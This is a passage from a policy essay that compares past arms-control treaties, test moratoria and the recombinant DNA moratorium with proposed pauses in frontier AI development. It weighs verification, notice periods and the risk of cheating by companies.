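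Few laboratories could do the experiments covered by the moratorium. The people who ran those laboratories mostly knew each other, and many depended on the same funder. Biologists also had little to gain from cheating, because they would have wanted credit for their results, and publishing them would have exposed the breach. Hardly any industry existed to oppose the moratorium, and Genentech, the first big company in the field, started only in 1976.

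The date probably mattered as much as any of this. Waiting seven months does a laboratory little harm, and scientists who thought the danger exaggerated could make their case at Asilomar. The moratorium had no real fallback plan, but it did have an agreed way to end if it succeeded, which most of the other cases lacked. Finke surveyed eight treaties or groups of treaties, from the naval treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement, and found that none defined the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled.

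AI developers are in a harder position than the parties to military and diplomatic agreements. A company can earn a great deal from a new model without revealing when the model was trained, and its investors want it to beat companies that other investors own. The closest thing AI developers have to a shared funder is the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

### The cases side by side

The table leaves out a lot, particularly in the Afghan case, where the parties that lost most had not signed the agreement.

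| Case | Who makes the promise | Legal force | What outsiders can see | Who declares a breach | What a late party loses | Can it catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval holiday | States | Treaty | Ships under construction, but not their exact size | Each state | Better guns on a few ships | Yes, within years |
| Test moratorium | States | None | Atmospheric tests, but not small underground ones | Each state | Months of testing | Yes |
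| Sinai | States and the UN | Declarations, partly disputed | Troops and blockades | Each state | Territory | Only after many years |
| Afghanistan | The United States and the Taliban | Signed agreement without a judge | Troops and fighting | Each side | The government, and people left behind | No |
| Iran deal | States | Political deal backed by a UN resolution | Declared plants, while inspectors have access | Any party, though others may dispute it | Warning time | Not so far |
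| Recombinant DNA | Scientists | None, then conditions on grants | Published experiments | Other scientists and the funder | Credit for a discovery | Usually |
| AI company policies | Each company | Little | Released models | The company itself | Part of its lead | Uncertain |
| Pauses of 2026 | Each company | None | What the company announces | The company itself | Weeks | Probably |
| Draft AI treaties | States, on behalf of companies | Treaty, if anyone signs | Large data centres, but not what they compute | A council or each state | Possibly a decisive lead | Possibly not |

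Promises by states were often as weak as promises by companies. The nuclear powers stopped testing in reliance on public statements, and a new American administration had to work out what Dulles's assurance to Israel meant. The treaties were stronger mainly because leaving them took time. Japan had to wait two years after giving notice, whereas a company's leaders can rewrite its safety policy as soon as they agree on the new text. A company could create a similar delay on its own by promising to wait, say, three months before any change that weakens its conditions for pausing takes effect.

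AI commitments let an interested party decide when somebody has broken the agreement, as nearly every military and diplomatic case did. But most of the military breaches were obvious. Everyone knew within days that the Soviet Union had resumed testing, and within hours that Egypt had closed the strait. If a company breaks an AI pause, the others may not find out for months, and then they may argue about what they found. The closest precedent is Japan's secret battleship, which three governments suspected but could not prove.

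The last two columns matter most because they show how much a party risks by pausing alone. Britain put up with smaller guns, while Egypt lost all of Sinai in under a week. Nobody knows where AI falls between these cases. If two developers improve at the same rate, one that stops for six months will stay about six months behind, and may recover some of that by copying the leader, as Chinese developers have. If each model speeds up work on the next, the gap will widen. A careful company could accept a fairly long pause in the first situation but hardly any in the second, unless the others stopped too.

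### What happens during a notice period

METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Several estimates from 2026 suggest that this length is doubling about every four months. If that continues, it will grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/4) over a notice period of *m* months.

The table applies this to some notice periods from the naval treaty to the present. START was the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, and New START was its successor.

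| Notice period | Where it appears | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Washington naval treaty | 6 | 64-fold |
| 12 months | Paris Agreement, MIRI's draft AI treaty | 3 | 8-fold |
| 6 months | START | 1.5 | 2.8-fold |
| 4 months | Finke's proposal | 1 | 2-fold |
| 3 months | Test ban treaty of 1963, New START | 0.75 | 1.7-fold |

A battleship of the 1930s took about four years to build, so a two-year notice period ended long before anyone could finish a new one. On this trend, AI would go in the same two years from tasks that need an hour to tasks that need 64 hours, more than a week and a half of full-time work.

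The 64-fold figure is not a forecast. METR considers its measurements for the most capable models unreliable because it has too few long tasks to test them on. If the doubling time were eight months instead of four, growth over two years would be eight-fold. A model that can handle tasks twice as long is also not necessarily twice as dangerous.

A real pause would also slow the trend, because a member that has given notice cannot lawfully do the largest training runs until the notice period ends. The figures in the table are closer to what a country outside the agreement, or a member already cheating, could achieve while the others waited.

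A long notice period can keep a country in an agreement for most of the term of a government that wants to leave, and AI negotiators would give up this protection if they chose short notice. The United States announced in June 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement, but the treaty allowed no notice in its first three years and then required a year's wait. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after a presidential election, and the winner took the country back in after 107 days, although it withdrew again a few years later. The 41 months between the first announcement and the exit would cover about ten doublings in AI, or more than a thousand-fold growth. Few governments would agree to wait that long if a rival outside the agreement was advancing at a similar speed.

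Data centres still take months to build. An agreement triggered by the start of construction would give its members months more warning than one triggered by a dangerous test result, unless the builder already had enough data centres.

### Where a pause in AI might be easier

A handful of companies in two countries train the most capable AI models, while the NPT has about 190 members. In the stag hunt example at the start, five parties that were each 90% reliable narrowly failed to pause. Four such parties would narrowly succeed, because the chance that the other three all comply is 73%. With so few parties, though, losing even one leading developer might end a pause in AI, whereas the NPT survived North Korea's departure.

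The largest data centres are also hard to hide. To learn what developers are training there, monitors would have to combine satellite images with access to the building or the chips, much as nuclear inspectors combine satellite images with access to sites.

Companies answer to courts and regulators in a way that governments do not. Nobody could have ordered Khrushchev to stop testing, but the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, according to Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. The company could comply only by switching them off for everyone. Amir uses the episode to argue that a halt achieves little, because Anthropic said that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had prompted it. But the episode also shows that a government can stop a company quickly. A fallback that relied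 on national regulators might therefore work faster than one that relied on the Security Council, as long as the governments still wanted the pause.

Investors could discourage cheating or encourage it. Fortna argues that the more a state depends on outside support, the more it suffers when monitors publicise a violation. AI companies depend on outsiders for money, chips and often computing power, so being exposed as cheats might hurt them badly. But it might not hurt them at all if the cheating had produced the best product on the market. Antitrust law would also restrict American companies that tried to punish a cheat together.

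### Is nuclear arms control the right model?

Many proposals for limiting AI borrow from nuclear arms control, with good reason. Both deal with a technology that could kill enormous numbers of people in countries that had no say in its development. Nuclear treaties such as START have also set detailed technical limits and required intrusive inspections. When START expired in 2009, many experts described the loss of on-site inspections in Russia as losing "the holy grail". More than a year passed before New START restored them.

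The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is perhaps an even closer precedent, because it restricted future technology as well as existing weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each gave up defences that might have brought an advantage. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, citing the threat from terrorists and rogue states.

Amir doubts that anyone could enforce such limits on AI, because American controls on chip exports did not stop the Chinese chipmaker SMIC from producing 7-nanometre processors for a Huawei phone within a year. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since the United States imposed those controls on a country that had not agreed to them and had strong reasons to evade them. The example shows how well China can cope with being denied chips, but it is little evidence of whether China would keep an agreement it had wanted.

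Nuclear arms control may be a poor model for an AI pause. A country with enough missiles to survive an attack and strike back is fairly safe even if its rival has more, so small violations rarely threaten its survival. AI may offer no such protection if a modest lead can grow. Pausing AI would also cost companies and their customers money every month, whereas stored warheads earn nothing. The DNA moratorium is a more useful guide to lifting a pause, because nobody expects warheads to become safe after further research.

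Nuclear treaties have a mixed record too. Russia suspended its participation in New START, accusing the United States of not complying, and the treaty has since expired without a replacement.

Much depends on how frightened governments are. Finke suggests that states accepted nuclear inspections they would otherwise have found expensive and intrusive because they believed nuclear war was a real possibility. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at a third or more. Finke assumes that any governments willing to negotiate limits on AI would fear it in much the same way. If they see AI mainly as a source of economic growth with some serious side effects, climate agreements are probably the better comparison. Parties to the Paris Agreement had to submit new emissions targets by February 2025, but only 57 of the 194 had done so by that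 September.
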